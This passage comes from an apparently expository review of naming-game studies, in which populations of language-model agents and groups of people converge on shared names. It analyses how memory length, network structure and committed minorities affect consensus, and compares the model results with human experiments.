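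Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He used the original prompt with six models and found that β declined with list length for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. When he added the number of supporters of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, the decline disappeared. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority almost perfectly at every length, and β stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model. He therefore attributes the size limit to models' difficulty in detecting a narrow majority in a long list.

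His limits are not comparable with the earlier ones, because he defines the limit as the population size at which β falls to 1. By that definition, GPT-4o's limit is about 900 instead of 80, and DeepSeek has no limit. Under the stricter rule of ½ ln N, a constant β of 1.9 would allow full agreement only up to about 45 agents. In a larger DeepSeek group, about 97% of the agents would stay on one side, but the group would rarely be unanimous.

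One of Itkin's controls also counts against his explanation. When he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its answers did not become less reliable as the list grew. This suggests that the model could read the list well enough, although Itkin treats it as support for a perception limit. The result fits the counting test by De Marzo and colleagues, and suggests that the model has trouble moving from recognising the majority to joining it. Stating the totals may help by making the majority harder to ignore.

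## How do memory length and the network of contacts affect agreement?

In most experiments so far, agents remember their last five interactions and can meet anyone in the population. Several 2026 studies changed one or both of these settings. Agents need some memory to agree at all, but a longer memory often slows agreement or leaves more names in use, and its effect depends on who can meet whom.

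### From no memory to long memory

Agents with no record of play have nothing to connect one choice to the next. Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested such agents in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, using well-mixed populations of ten with ten names to choose from. Every agent played once per round for 200 rounds, or 100 population rounds. The table shows how many of nine runs ended with all ten agents picking the same name.

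| Model | No memory | Last 3 interactions | Last 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The useful part of an agent's record is what its partners played. When Saab and Abdallah deleted the names partners had played from the agents' records, consensus disappeared in every setting they tried. Shuffling the order of each agent's entries did little harm to consensus.

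Qwen2.5 14B was the exception. Its populations reached agreement at some point in all 18 runs with memory, but then kept losing it. One reason may be that this model gives too much weight to its latest partner. When four entries in a record favoured one name and only the latest favoured another, the 14B model preferred the latest name in 68.6% of tests, compared with 2.7% for the 32B model. A single stray choice can therefore make an agent switch names even when it has seen almost nothing but agreement. However, the researchers don't consider this a full explanation, because populations always recovered after one conflicting entry was planted. It also isn't clear why a memory of ten did worse than a memory of three.

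In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how memory length affects the speed of agreement in well-mixed populations that combined three models. In their game, a speaker utters one of three names and only the listener records it. Before the game begins, each agent's record is filled with the name assigned to its model, so the population starts in complete disagreement. The number of interactions to consensus grew roughly as H^0.6 to H^0.9, where H is the memory window, so doubling the window multiplied the number of interactions by roughly 1.5 to 1.9.

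Minegishi and colleagues suggest that a longer record takes longer to overwrite, because each interaction replaces only one entry. Their starting conditions probably exaggerate this effect, because agents in the usual game start with empty records and have nothing to overwrite at first.

### Sixteen agents with three contacts each

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert varied both memory length and the network of contacts in 432 runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each run had 16 agents, and each agent could meet only three others. The runs covered eight networks and three memory windows (two, five and ten), with 18 runs for each combination. At each step, the simulation picked one of the network's 24 links at random, and the two linked agents played.

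Four of the networks are labelled "decentralised" and four "centralised". The labels are a little misleading, since every agent has exactly three contacts and no network has a hub. In the centralised networks, an agent's contacts are often linked to each other, which creates tight clusters with few links between them. The two most distant agents are six to nine links apart, compared with three to six in the decentralised networks.

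Each run lasted 1,600 interactions, or 100 population rounds of 16 interactions each. A round gives each agent two turns on average, not one as Mehdizadeh and Hilbert write. Over a whole run, each agent had about 200 turns and each link was used about 67 times.

These are the average success rates over the last 50 interactions:

| Memory window | Decentralised networks | Centralised networks |
|---|---|---|
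| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

Agents with longer memories matched less often on both kinds of network, and the drop was much larger on the decentralised ones. Only agents with a memory of two on decentralised networks came close to complete agreement.

A population can be divided even when its success rate is around 90%. If the two agents at the ends of one link always play different names and all other neighbours match, the success rate is 23/24, or 95.8%. With two such links it is 91.7%, and with three it is 87.5%. The averages for the centralised networks all lie between 87.5% and 95.8%.

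Mehdizadeh and Hilbert therefore also counted the names still in use at the end. Longer memories left more names on both kinds of network, and centralised networks kept more names than decentralised ones. With a memory of ten, the decentralised networks had fewer names but also fewer matches, probably because two clusters in a centralised network may touch at only one or two links, while a border through a decentralised network has to cross more. The count is a crude measure, though, because one stray letter adds as much to it as a whole cluster with its own name.

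### Settling is not consensus

The researchers also measured how long each run took to settle. They define this as the first interaction after which the number of names in use never again rises more than half a name above its average at the end of the run. If a run ends with three names, it has settled once it is down to three for good. The average settling times, in interactions, were:

| Memory window | Decentralised networks | Centralised networks |
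|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 |
| 5 | 482 | 284 |
| 10 | 615 | 190 |

With a memory of ten, centralised networks settled about three times as fast as decentralised ones. They also stopped with more names still in use, so they needed less agreement to settle, and the fastest populations in the table are among the most divided.

A long memory could freeze the division between two clusters. Suppose an agent on the border has two contacts that always play Q and one that always plays M. The agent plays the more common name in its record, and follows its latest partner if the names are tied. With a memory of two, it plays M a third of the time. With a memory of ten, it plays M only about 14% of the time, because ten interactions rarely give M a majority. The agent with the long memory therefore mostly stays with Q and the border stays where it is, whereas the agent with the short memory often passes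 M on to its other contacts, so the border can move and one of the names can disappear. In the classic game on a grid, drifting borders eventually eliminate all names but one.

Long memories also preserve outdated information. Suppose an agent's record contains only Q, but all its contacts have switched to M. By the same rule, an agent that remembers two turns will play Q once more before switching, while one that remembers ten turns will play Q five more times. Each of those choices enters a neighbour's record, where it can remain for another ten turns. On a decentralised network, where few clusters can keep a local name in use, this mainly delays agreement.

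The settling times are weaker evidence for that delay than the success rates. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert repeated the calculation with different tolerances and report that longer memories slow decentralised networks at any tolerance up to 1.5 names. Their figures don't fully support this. With a tolerance of one name, decentralised networks settle after 303, 210 and 322 interactions for memories of two, five and ten. They now settle fastest with a memory of five, and the times for two and ten hardly differ. The opposite trend on centralised networks is much more robust, with times of 424, 93 and 70 at the same tolerance.

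### Agents between clusters

Agents that connected separate parts of a network matched their partners less often than other agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured an agent's position by its betweenness, the share of shortest routes between other agents that pass through it. An agent whose betweenness was 0.1 above its network's average had a success rate about 5 percentage points lower with a memory of two, and about 7 points lower with a memory of five or ten. The pattern appeared in all eight networks. Agents whose contacts were also connected to each other had above-average success rates, and this advantage grew with memory length.

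A bridging agent has contacts that use different names. If two of them always play Q and one always plays M, the agent can succeed at most two thirds of the time on average, whichever name it chooses.

The researchers think that longer memories make this worse by keeping more conflicting interactions on record. But in the border example, with its contacts' choices fixed, the agent would match about 56% of the time with a memory of two and 62% with a memory of ten, because the longer record makes it play the safer name more often. Bridging agents may instead do worse with long memories because more borders are left at the end of those runs.

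### Thousands of agents on sparse networks

Passaro and colleagues studied much larger networks in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They reused the stored policies of Flint and colleagues, in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The researchers simulated each condition 1,000 times, or 300 times for the largest populations, on four kinds of network. With 10,000 agents, the networks looked like this:

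| Network | Contacts per agent |
|---|---|
| Full (well-mixed) | 9,999 |
| Uneven, with hubs | 8.64 on average, from 4 to 100 |
| Nearly even | 4.76 on average, at least 4 |
| Regular | exactly 4 |

Populations of QwQ-32B, GPT-4o and Phi-4 generally reached consensus fastest on the full network, followed by the uneven, nearly even and regular networks. This order held at every population size. Across eleven word pairs, QwQ-32B populations took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree on the regular network as on the full one, and the ratio was largest for "she" and "he".

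The networks rank in the same order by speed and by average number of contacts, so the hubs may have little effect on speed. To isolate the effect of the number of contacts, Passaro and colleagues raised it on the regular network. With 16 contacts per agent, no QwQ-32B pair took more than 1.8 times as long as on the full network, and with 256 contacts the delay was at most 5%. Consensus in the classic game also came sooner when agents had more contacts, according to *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks*. It came later when more of an agent's contacts were also connected to each other, even if the number of contacts stayed the same.

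Llama 3.1 didn't follow the pattern. For three of its word pairs, the order of the networks was completely reversed, and for another three, the network made no detectable difference. For two more pairs, agreement was fastest on the full network, and the other three networks were indistinguishable in speed.

In the uneven network, hubs with at least 36 contacts took part in about 12.6 times as many interactions as agents with four or five. Yet the agents with few contacts typically needed only about 1.5 times as long to reach the same success rate. By that measure, an agent's success depends more on how close the whole population is to agreement than on its own experience.

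### When the network changes the outcome

The network rarely changed which word won. In experiments by Passaro and colleagues, 42 combinations of model and word pair reached consensus in every run on every network. In 40 of them, the same word won most runs under every condition.

Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When its populations chose between "she" and "he" on the full network, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run in larger populations. On the regular network, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. "Tall" won at least 99.5% of runs against "short" on the full network, but "short" won at least 94.5% on the regular one. Chance can't explain these reversals, because they became stronger as the populations grew.

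It is not yet known why a sparse network can change which word wins. In well-mixed GPT-4o populations, agreement on either word is stable, so the winner depends on which word the population starts moving towards early in the game. A sparse network may change which records are common at that stage, and so lead the population to agree on the other word.

The network can also decide whether a population agrees at all. Well-mixed Llama 3.1 populations of 1,000 or more agents never agreed on "young" or "old" within the limit of 100,000 population rounds. The same policy produced agreement on two of the sparse networks:

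| Network | Runs that agreed on "young" or "old" | Median population rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full | none | – |
| Uneven, with hubs | 7% with 1,000 agents, none in larger populations | 594 |
| Nearly even | all | 108 with 1,000 agents, 267 with 100,000 |
| Regular | all | 64 with 1,000 agents, 79 with 100,000 |

Sparse networks barely helped with the other problem pair, "more" and "less". Only 10% of runs agreed on one of those words, and only with 1,000 agents on the regular network.

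An agent on a sparse network has few contacts and meets the same ones repeatedly. To separate these two features, Passaro and colleagues ran a control that kept each agent's number of contacts but redrew all the links before every interaction. Physicists call this an annealed network. An agent with four contacts still has four, but different ones each time, so it can't build up a shared history with any of them. If all agents have the same number of contacts, this amounts to a well-mixed population.

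With reshuffled contacts, no run agreed on "young" or "old" at any population size. Restoring consensus therefore requires agents to keep meeting the same partners, not just to have few contacts. As a check on the method, the researchers also reshuffled contacts for Llama 3.1's choice between "African" and "White", and those populations still agreed every time.

Repeated meetings slow agreement for most word pairs. The researchers also reshuffled contacts on the uneven network for the 42 combinations that always reach consensus. Populations then agreed faster in 31 of them, equally fast in eight and more slowly in three. Consensus times fell most in the ten slowest combinations, by 45%. As on a lattice in the classic game, quick agreement between neighbours delays agreement across the population.

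With "young" and "old", the problem is instead that stray uses of "old" multiply when nearly every agent in a well-mixed Llama 3.1 population uses "young". Fixed contacts evidently help limit these stray uses, but the control doesn't show how.

### Choosing who meets

On a network, there are two obvious ways to pick a pair at random. The simulation can draw a link and let the agents at its ends play, or draw an agent and then one of its contacts. If an agent has k contacts and the average is ⟨k⟩, the first rule gives it 2k/⟨k⟩ turns per population round. The second gives it about 1 + k/⟨k⟩, because every agent is equally likely to be drawn first. On the uneven network with 10,000 agents, this comes to:

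| Agent | Turns per round, random link | Turns per round, random agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 contacts | 0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 55 contacts | 12.7 | about 7.4 |

The choice of rule made little difference. QwQ-32B, GPT-4o and Phi-4 had the same order of speeds under both rules, and the two GPT-4o reversals appeared under both. For Llama 3.1, only one of eight tests showed a significant difference between networks, with random links and 100,000 agents (p = 0.029). With eight tests, one significant result could easily be chance. The two rules are equivalent on networks where everyone has the same number of contacts, including those of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert.

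Pairing agents by similarity affects agreement far more. Saab and Abdallah let two agents meet only if they had assigned similar probabilities to the ten names in the previous round. In 126 runs with Qwen2.5 32B agents that had a memory, all ten agents played in every round, yet the population never agreed, even briefly. With random pairing, the same agents reached stable consensus in all 18 runs. Once groups of agents prefer different names, the similarity rule stops the groups from meeting, so agents encounter only their own group's name.

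In populations combining four small models, the similarity rule also left some agents without a partner for long stretches. Among runs with memory, 21 of 126 ended in consensus under this rule. Giving the same participants random partners raised this to 31, and also spreading the same number of interactions evenly over all ten agents raised it to 78. Uneven participation was therefore a larger obstacle to consensus in these populations than the choice of partner.

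### Is the population fragmented or just slow?

The two network studies may have reached different results because their simulations ran for different lengths of time. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert stopped after 100 population rounds and found that several names often survived. Passaro and colleagues let their simulations run for up to 100,000 rounds, and nearly all of their sparse populations agreed on one name.

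With a limit of 100 rounds, Passaro and colleagues would also have recorded many failures. On the nearly even network, populations of 1,000 Llama 3.1 agents took a median of 108 rounds to agree on "young" or "old", so more than half of those runs would have counted as fragmented.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert justify their limit of 1,600 interactions with a result from the classic game, in which the number of interactions needed for consensus on sparse networks grows as N^1.4. For 16 agents, N^1.4 is about 49, so the limit looks generous. However, this growth rate leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give the actual number of interactions needed. It also comes from simulations with at least 1,000 agents and doesn't apply to networks made up of separate communities.

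When a network contains separate communities, several names can stay in use for a very long time. *The Naming Game in Social Networks* reports simulations of the classic game on a real friendship network of 1,127 pupils from a high school and a middle school. After 10,000 population rounds, only 10% of runs had reached a single name, while 35% had two names and 55% had three. In one run, the surviving names followed the division between the schools and, within the high school, between black and white pupils. On an artificial network with the same number of agents, average number of contacts and amount of clustering, but no separate communities, the agents always agreed. So agents can stay divided for a long time even if they aren't language models and don't have a long memory window.

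Even these divided populations could still agree eventually by chance. For practical purposes, the question is how quickly the waiting time grows with the population. Llama 3.1 populations choosing between "more" and "less" show the difference clearly:

| Agents | Mean rounds to consensus, full network | Mean rounds to consensus, regular network with four contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 955 | 42 |
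| 200 | 188,700 | 87 |

On the full network, doubling the population multiplies the time to reach agreement by almost 200, so in practice a slightly larger population will never agree. On the regular network, doubling the population only doubles the time at these sizes. All of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's populations had 16 agents, so their results can't show how the time grows with population size.

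Centralised networks with a memory of ten reached their final number of names after 190 interactions on average, or about 12 population rounds, and kept it for the remaining 88 rounds, so their division looks lasting. With a memory of two, the same networks took 926 interactions on average, so many runs were still losing names in the second half. Some may not have finished, because the definition gives a settling time even to a run that was still losing names when it stopped. Many of these populations would probably have reached a single name given more time.

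The decentralised networks are closer to the random networks of the larger study, and both studies include a memory of five. Yet Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents matched only 91.5% of the time at the end, below the 98% that Passaro and colleagues require. Short games may not be the only reason, because the agents also had ten names instead of two and ran on a different model at its default settings. Those settings include some randomness, so occasional stray letters could keep the agents below 98% indefinitely. Longer runs would show whether the remaining mismatches disappear. Running a tenth of the 432 games ten times as long would take about as many model calls as the original study.

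## How large a minority can overturn a settled name?

To measure how stable a settled name is, researchers start a population in full consensus, with only that name in every agent's record, and make some of the agents play the other name at every meeting. These agents are called a committed minority. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that brings the rest of the population over to its name. Committed agents count as part of the population, so six in a population of 24 make up 25%.

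In the classic two-name game, a smaller group normally loses to a larger one. But a minority that never gives up its name can win with only about 10% of the population, as Baronchelli explains in *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017).

### The threshold in the classic model

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, derived this figure. Everyone starts with name B except a share p of agents committed to A. If n_A, n_B and n_AB now count only the uncommitted agents, the rate equations from the two-name game each gain one term:

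dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_A n_AB + (3/2) p n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_B n_AB − p n_B

The new term in the first equation covers agents that know both names and meet a committed agent. They always settle on A if the committed agent speaks, and half the time if it listens. The new term in the second equation covers agents that know only B and hear A from a committed speaker. They add A to their lists and so leave the B-only group.

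Below the threshold of p = 0.0979, the population can stay in a mixed state in which most agents still have only B. Committed agents keep adding A to other agents' lists, and meetings in which two agents agree on B keep deleting it. As p rises towards the threshold, the B-only share falls only to 65% of the population. Just above the threshold, the mixed state disappears and everyone ends up with A.

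In a finite population, A always wins eventually, because the committed agents never let it disappear. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents, N, when the committed minority is below the threshold, but only as ln N when it is above. In a population of thousands, a minority below the threshold will practically never win. In a population of 24, a run of chance meetings can let such a minority win, so the measured critical mass depends partly on how long the researchers wait.

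### The experiment with people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes ten groups of 20 participants with a financial incentive to agree on a linguistic norm. Once a group had a norm, the researchers' confederates began promoting an alternative. According to the study's supplementary materials, the researchers randomly assigned participants to groups in which any member could meet any other, and varied the share of confederates between conditions.

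Confederates consistently overturned the established behaviour once they reached a critical mass, which Ashery and colleagues put at 25% and Bin Tareaf places between 21% and 25%. The exact figure is uncertain because the experiment had only ten groups spread over several shares of confederates, so each share could be tested only a few times. Both estimates fall within the range of 10% to 40% that Ashery and colleagues give for theoretical models.

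### Four language models

Ashery and colleagues tested their four models with the names Q and M. M is the strong name and Q the weak one.

| Model | Agents | Memory window | Runs per test | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48 | 3 | 3 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 24 | 5 | 10 | 10 (41.7%) | 0 |
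| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 10 | 5 (20.8%) | 5 (20.8%) |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 24 | 5 | 10 | 16 (66.7%) | 11 (45.8%) |

In all three Llama populations, the strong name took more committed agents to overturn. Claude populations showed no difference, which fits with there being only weak evidence that they favour M at all. However, one agent is 4.2% of a population of 24, so the test would miss a small difference.

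Overturning M in Llama 2 populations took 16 agents, a majority of the 24. Fifteen were not enough, even though at least 15 of an ordinary agent's 23 possible partners would then have been playing Q. Playing Q would have earned that agent an average of at least 48 points per meeting, compared with at most 2 for playing M. Llama 2's agents evidently don't reliably choose the name with the higher expected payoff, at least not within the time allowed.

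### A consensus that collapses unaided

The zero for Llama 3.1 means that consensus on Q breaks down without any committed agents. When Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's record with Q and let the population play normally, it switched to M immediately. Llama 3.1 populations that started on M stayed there with minor fluctuations, and populations of the other three models kept whichever name they started with.

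The early choices of Llama 3.1 agents suggest how this happens. After matching on Q twice, an agent still plays M about 1.1% of the time. At that rate, a population of 24 would produce a stray M roughly every two population rounds. An agent that has matched on Q once and then meets a partner who plays M usually plays M next. Agents with full records of five interactions are presumably more cautious, but not enough to keep the population on Q.

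A consensus that gives way with no committed agents is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because it isn't self-perpetuating. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, by Passaro and colleagues, reports 15 test conditions in which this happened and excludes them when calculating typical critical masses for each model. All 15 involved Llama 3.1 populations that started on "her" instead of "his", or on "short" instead of "tall".

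A fragile consensus can also last until something disturbs it. Llama 3 populations stayed on Q when left alone, but one committed agent among 48 was enough to overturn it. On networks where agents had unequal numbers of contacts, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 overturned the weak word for six of nine Llama 3.1 word pairs. Ordinary agents in these populations probably play the other name too rarely to start a change, but the name spreads once a committed agent keeps playing it.

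### Wide and deep basins

Ashery and colleagues explain a name's strength by its basin of attraction. A wide basin means many starting points lead to the name. The basin's "pull" is how well the consensus resists disturbances and how quickly the population returns to it after one. They describe the strong name's basin as wider and deeper than the weak name's.

To compare basins of attraction, the researchers started populations of 24 on M and followed them for 100 population rounds, with and without one agent committed to Q. Llama 3.1 agents sometimes strayed from M even without the committed agent, but the population always returned to it. Llama 3 agents never strayed without the committed agent, but when it was present, some briefly had records that contained only successful meetings on Q. This fits the critical masses needed to overturn M, which are 41.7% for Llama 3.1 and 12.5% for Llama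 3.

How often a name wins from empty records is a poor guide to how hard it is to overturn later, at least when comparing models. M won more reliably from empty records with Llama 3 than with Claude, yet overturning it took a larger share of committed agents in Claude populations. The basin account also mostly describes how populations respond to disturbances, and doesn't predict a critical mass from a model's policy.

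### How precise are the counts?

The counts for Llama 3 are the least certain. At 95% confidence, the true chance of success could be as low as 37% when three runs out of three succeed, and as low as 74% when ten out of ten do.

The test for success is also unreliable when only one of 48 agents is committed. A consensus counts as overturned when 95% of recent interactions match, but that agent takes part in only about 4% of interactions. A population that ignored it would therefore match about 96% of the time and could pass the test. Ashery and colleagues also tracked how often agents produced the new name, which is better evidence that the population switched.

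Llama 3's shorter memory window makes its results hard to compare with the others. In a rough calculation that isn't part of the study, ordinary agents in a very large population always play the name their remembered partners chose most often. To overturn the settled name, the committed share then has to exceed about 11% if agents remember three interactions and about 17% if they remember five. The shorter memory may therefore explain part of Llama 3's apparent fragility, but it can't explain the difference between its results for M and Q, because both used the same window.

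For the other three models, the whole change had to happen within 30 population rounds. That gives each agent about 60 turns, enough to replace its entire record 12 times. Smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time, so these counts may overestimate the minority needed to eventually overturn a name. For Llama 3, the researchers first found the smallest minority that overturned Q and then allowed the same amount of time for M. The results for all four models come from a single pair of names.

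### Smaller models and ten names

SILICA, the benchmark Bin Tareaf built for his study, includes a version of the test with 24 agents and ten names. In one run with Qwen3-32B, he committed six agents (25%) to a rival name, which had fully replaced the old one after 162 interactions, or just under seven population rounds. The committed agents never switched, so every mismatch with one of them gave an ordinary agent a reason to change.

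Bin Tareaf presents this run as an illustration and not as additional evidence. Six agents were also more than Qwen3-32B populations usually need. He tested minorities of between 10% and 40%, and defined the critical mass as the smallest tested share that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs:

| Critical mass | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
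| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini |
| Not reached at 40% | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |

Two other models formed no convention to overturn, and he did not run the test on the twelfth. None of the seven measured values falls between 21% and 25%, the range he gives for the human threshold. But that range is only four points wide and the measured values are ten points apart, so the comparison is coarse. He also reports only one value per model, although the critical mass can depend heavily on which name is already established.

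### Ten thousand agents

Passaro and colleagues measured critical mass more precisely, using stored policies and populations of 10,000 agents, each with a memory of five. They defined it as the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the settled word in at least half of 200 runs, and located it to within one percentage point. The table gives the median across word pairs, with the committed agents placed at random. On the regular network, every agent has four fixed contacts.

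| Model | Strong word, well-mixed | Strong word, regular network | Weak word, well-mixed | Weak word, regular network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

These results confirm that the strong word is usually harder to overturn. In well-mixed populations, overturning it took a larger committed share than overturning the other word in 34 of 44 combinations of model and word pair, with four ties.

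The network's effect varied by model. GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations were easier to overturn on the regular network than when well mixed, whichever word they started with. Llama 3.1's strong words were harder to overturn on the network. A result from a well-mixed population can therefore overstate or understate how stable the same model's conventions are on a network.

The position of the committed agents made a larger difference. Passaro and colleagues compared the best-connected positions, random positions and the least-connected positions on two networks. These are the median critical masses across all models, word pairs and starting words:

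| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network, with hubs | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least connected | 34.9% | 15.4% |

No condition reversed this order, though individual values varied widely. In seven conditions, all with committed agents in the least-connected positions, the word changed only when the entire population was committed.

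Much of the difference between positions seems to come from how often the committed agents play. If the simulation picks links at random, an agent takes turns in proportion to its number of contacts. On the uneven network, the best-connected 2.6% of agents have about six times the average number of contacts, so they take about 16% of all turns. The least-connected 34.9% have about half the average and also take about 16%. On the nearly even network, the same calculation gives about 13% for each of the three positions. On each network, the typical critical mass is therefore almost the same share of turns wherever the committed agents are. This comparison uses medians, so it may not hold for every model and word pair.

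## How do the results compare with experiments on people?

Ashery and colleagues based their game on one that people had played a decade earlier. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) asked groups of strangers online to name a face. They tested whether a group could settle on one name without a leader, a reward for group-wide agreement or information about what the rest of the group was doing.

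### Naming a face

The researchers recruited players for the "Name Game" through email advertisements over 140 days. People registered with a username and an avatar, then came back at a set time to play live. The researchers randomly assigned each player to a group and a place in its network. The main analysis covered 480 people in 13 groups: eight of 24, four of 48 and one of 96.

In each round, the software paired two players who were in contact and showed both a photograph of a face, which was the same in every round. Each had 20 seconds to type a name. If the names matched, both players earned $0.50, and if they differed, both lost $0.25, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. The players then saw each other's names and their updated earnings, and moved to another randomly chosen contact. Groups of 24 played 25 rounds on average, groups of 48 played 30, and the group of 96 played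 40.

Players did not learn how large the group was, how many contacts they had or which contact they were facing. Their screens showed a column of player icons, but it was identical in every condition. In surveys after five of the games, players' guesses about the group's size and their number of partners did not differ significantly between networks. Any difference in outcome should therefore come from who met whom, not from what the players knew.

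Players' contacts followed one of three patterns. On the ring, each player could meet the two nearest players on each side. On the random network, each player also had four fixed contacts, but they were scattered across the group. Under random mixing, anyone could meet anyone.

| Contact pattern | Groups | Average share of the group using the leading name |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 4 | 30% |
| Random network | 3 | 33% |
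| Random mixing | 6 | 96% |

A group-wide name emerged only under random mixing. In the groups of 24, the leading name had passed 60% by round 12, and everyone was using it between rounds 20 and 22.

The rings started faster, with some reaching a success rate of 50% as early as round 4, when players in the mixed groups were still mostly failing to match. But after 25 rounds, success on the rings and random networks had not risen above 75%, and no name ever had more than 45% of a group. Two players drawn at random from such a group would match at most 45% of the time, so a higher success rate means that neighbours agreed with each other and not with the rest of the group. On the ring, these clusters competed at their borders, as they do on a lattice in the classic game. On the random network, few of a player's contacts knew each other, but repeated meetings with the same four people were enough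 to keep rival names in use.

### How well does the classic game describe people?

Centola and Baronchelli compared each answer with the list of names that a classic agent would have held after the same history. The answer was on that list 95% of the time. They also simulated agents that followed the classic rules 95% of the time and otherwise answered at random, and could not distinguish the group behaviour of these agents from that of the classic game.

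The test behind the 95% figure is easier to pass than it sounds. It is strict after a match, when the list contains only one name, but after several mismatches the list is long and many answers pass. In a game with only two names, a mismatch can put both on the list, and then every answer passes. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct would pass about 99.7% of the time after one interaction, even though it copies its partner after nearly every mismatch. A classic agent with both names on its list would copy its partner only half the time.

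People also invented more names than classic agents do. In the classic game, a group of 24 invents about 12. The human groups of 24 that could type anything produced between 30 and 83. First turns can account for at most 24 names, so some players must have tried new ones later.

In a recent replication, people reached agreement more slowly than the classic game predicts. Priniski, Linford and colleagues (2026), in *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions*, had twelve groups of 20 or 50 people play a face-naming game for 40 rounds. Half the groups mixed at random, and the other half were arranged in a ring where each person had four contacts. A match earned a point, and the highest scorers received a $10 bonus. Everyone had first read about the Fukushima nuclear disaster, because the study also included a game about hashtags for it. The leading name again spread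 much faster under random mixing. In the study's statistical model, its growth per round was about 0.09 in mixed groups and 0.01 on rings.

By the last round, about 80% of the face-naming players were repeating one of their own earlier answers. Nearly everyone would do this in a group that had settled on a name, so some of the mixed groups had probably not fully agreed after 40 rounds. The 2015 groups of 24 had fully agreed by round 22. The weaker incentives may be one reason for the difference.

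Priniski and colleagues found that the variety of answers shrank more slowly than in the classic game. A model fit better when its agents drew some answers from the names people think of unprompted and the rest from their memory of play, relying more on memory as the game went on. This model has an extra setting to adjust, so some improvement is unsurprising, but the better fit still suggests that people's own ideas about names keep influencing their choices after the first move.

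### Two similar games

Ashery and colleagues kept much of the 2015 design, including a penalty half the size of the reward. The table compares the standard language-model run with the human groups that had random mixing.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 24, 48 or 96 | 24 |
| Names | anything the player types; ten listed names in one group | ten listed letters |
| Order of the list | shuffled once for each player | reshuffled at every interaction |
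| Lowest possible score | $0 | −250 points |
| Record of play | whatever the player remembers | last five interactions |
| Repetitions | six groups in total | 20 to 40 runs per model |

The closest human counterpart to the language-model game is a group of 24 people who chose from a list of the ten most popular names for American baby girls in 2012, such as Sophia, Emma and Isabella. Centola and Baronchelli added this group in case a name in the news had made agreement easier for the other groups, which typed their own names. It behaved like those groups, and so did a group on a ring that chose from the same list. Groups of people and groups of language models can each agree on one of ten listed names, but one human group is too few to tell whether they do so equally reliably.

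People and models also understood the game differently. People had signed up to play with a group, even if they didn't know its size, whereas a language model's prompt describes a long game with a single partner. According to *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, several participants in laboratory experiments guessed that their partner had changed. A person who realizes this has a reason to consider what people in general are playing rather than one partner's habits. The only hint of this in a model's prompt is the partner's apparent inconsistency.

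### Speed and group size

On average, each player takes one turn per round in the human experiment and two in the language model populations, so the table uses turns per player instead of rounds.

| Players, in groups of 24 with random mixing | Turns per player before agreement |
|---|---|
| People typing their own names | 20 to 22 |
| The three faster models of Ashery and colleagues | about 30 |
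| Five small models of Bin Tareaf, with lists shuffled for each agent | 6 to 11 |

People agree faster than one set of models and more slowly than the other, so neither people nor language models are faster in general. The tests for agreement also differ. The human success rate covers a single round of 12 interactions in a group of 24, so a group that matches 95% of the time would have a perfect round more than half the time.

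Group size had little effect on how quickly people or models reached agreement. The 96 people took about as long as the groups of 24, according to Centola and Baronchelli, and populations of 200 Llama 3 agents needed about as many population rounds as populations of 24. But the two results don't test the same prediction, because larger groups slow the classic game much more when players invent names freely than when they choose from a list. A single group of 96 is too little evidence to show whether people slow down in that way.

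Centola and Baronchelli could not recruit more than about 100 people to play at once, so the human data can't show whether large groups of people become more predictable, as the simulated populations of Flint and colleagues did. Testing this would take many groups of each size choosing between the same names.

### Why did people on sparse networks fail to agree?

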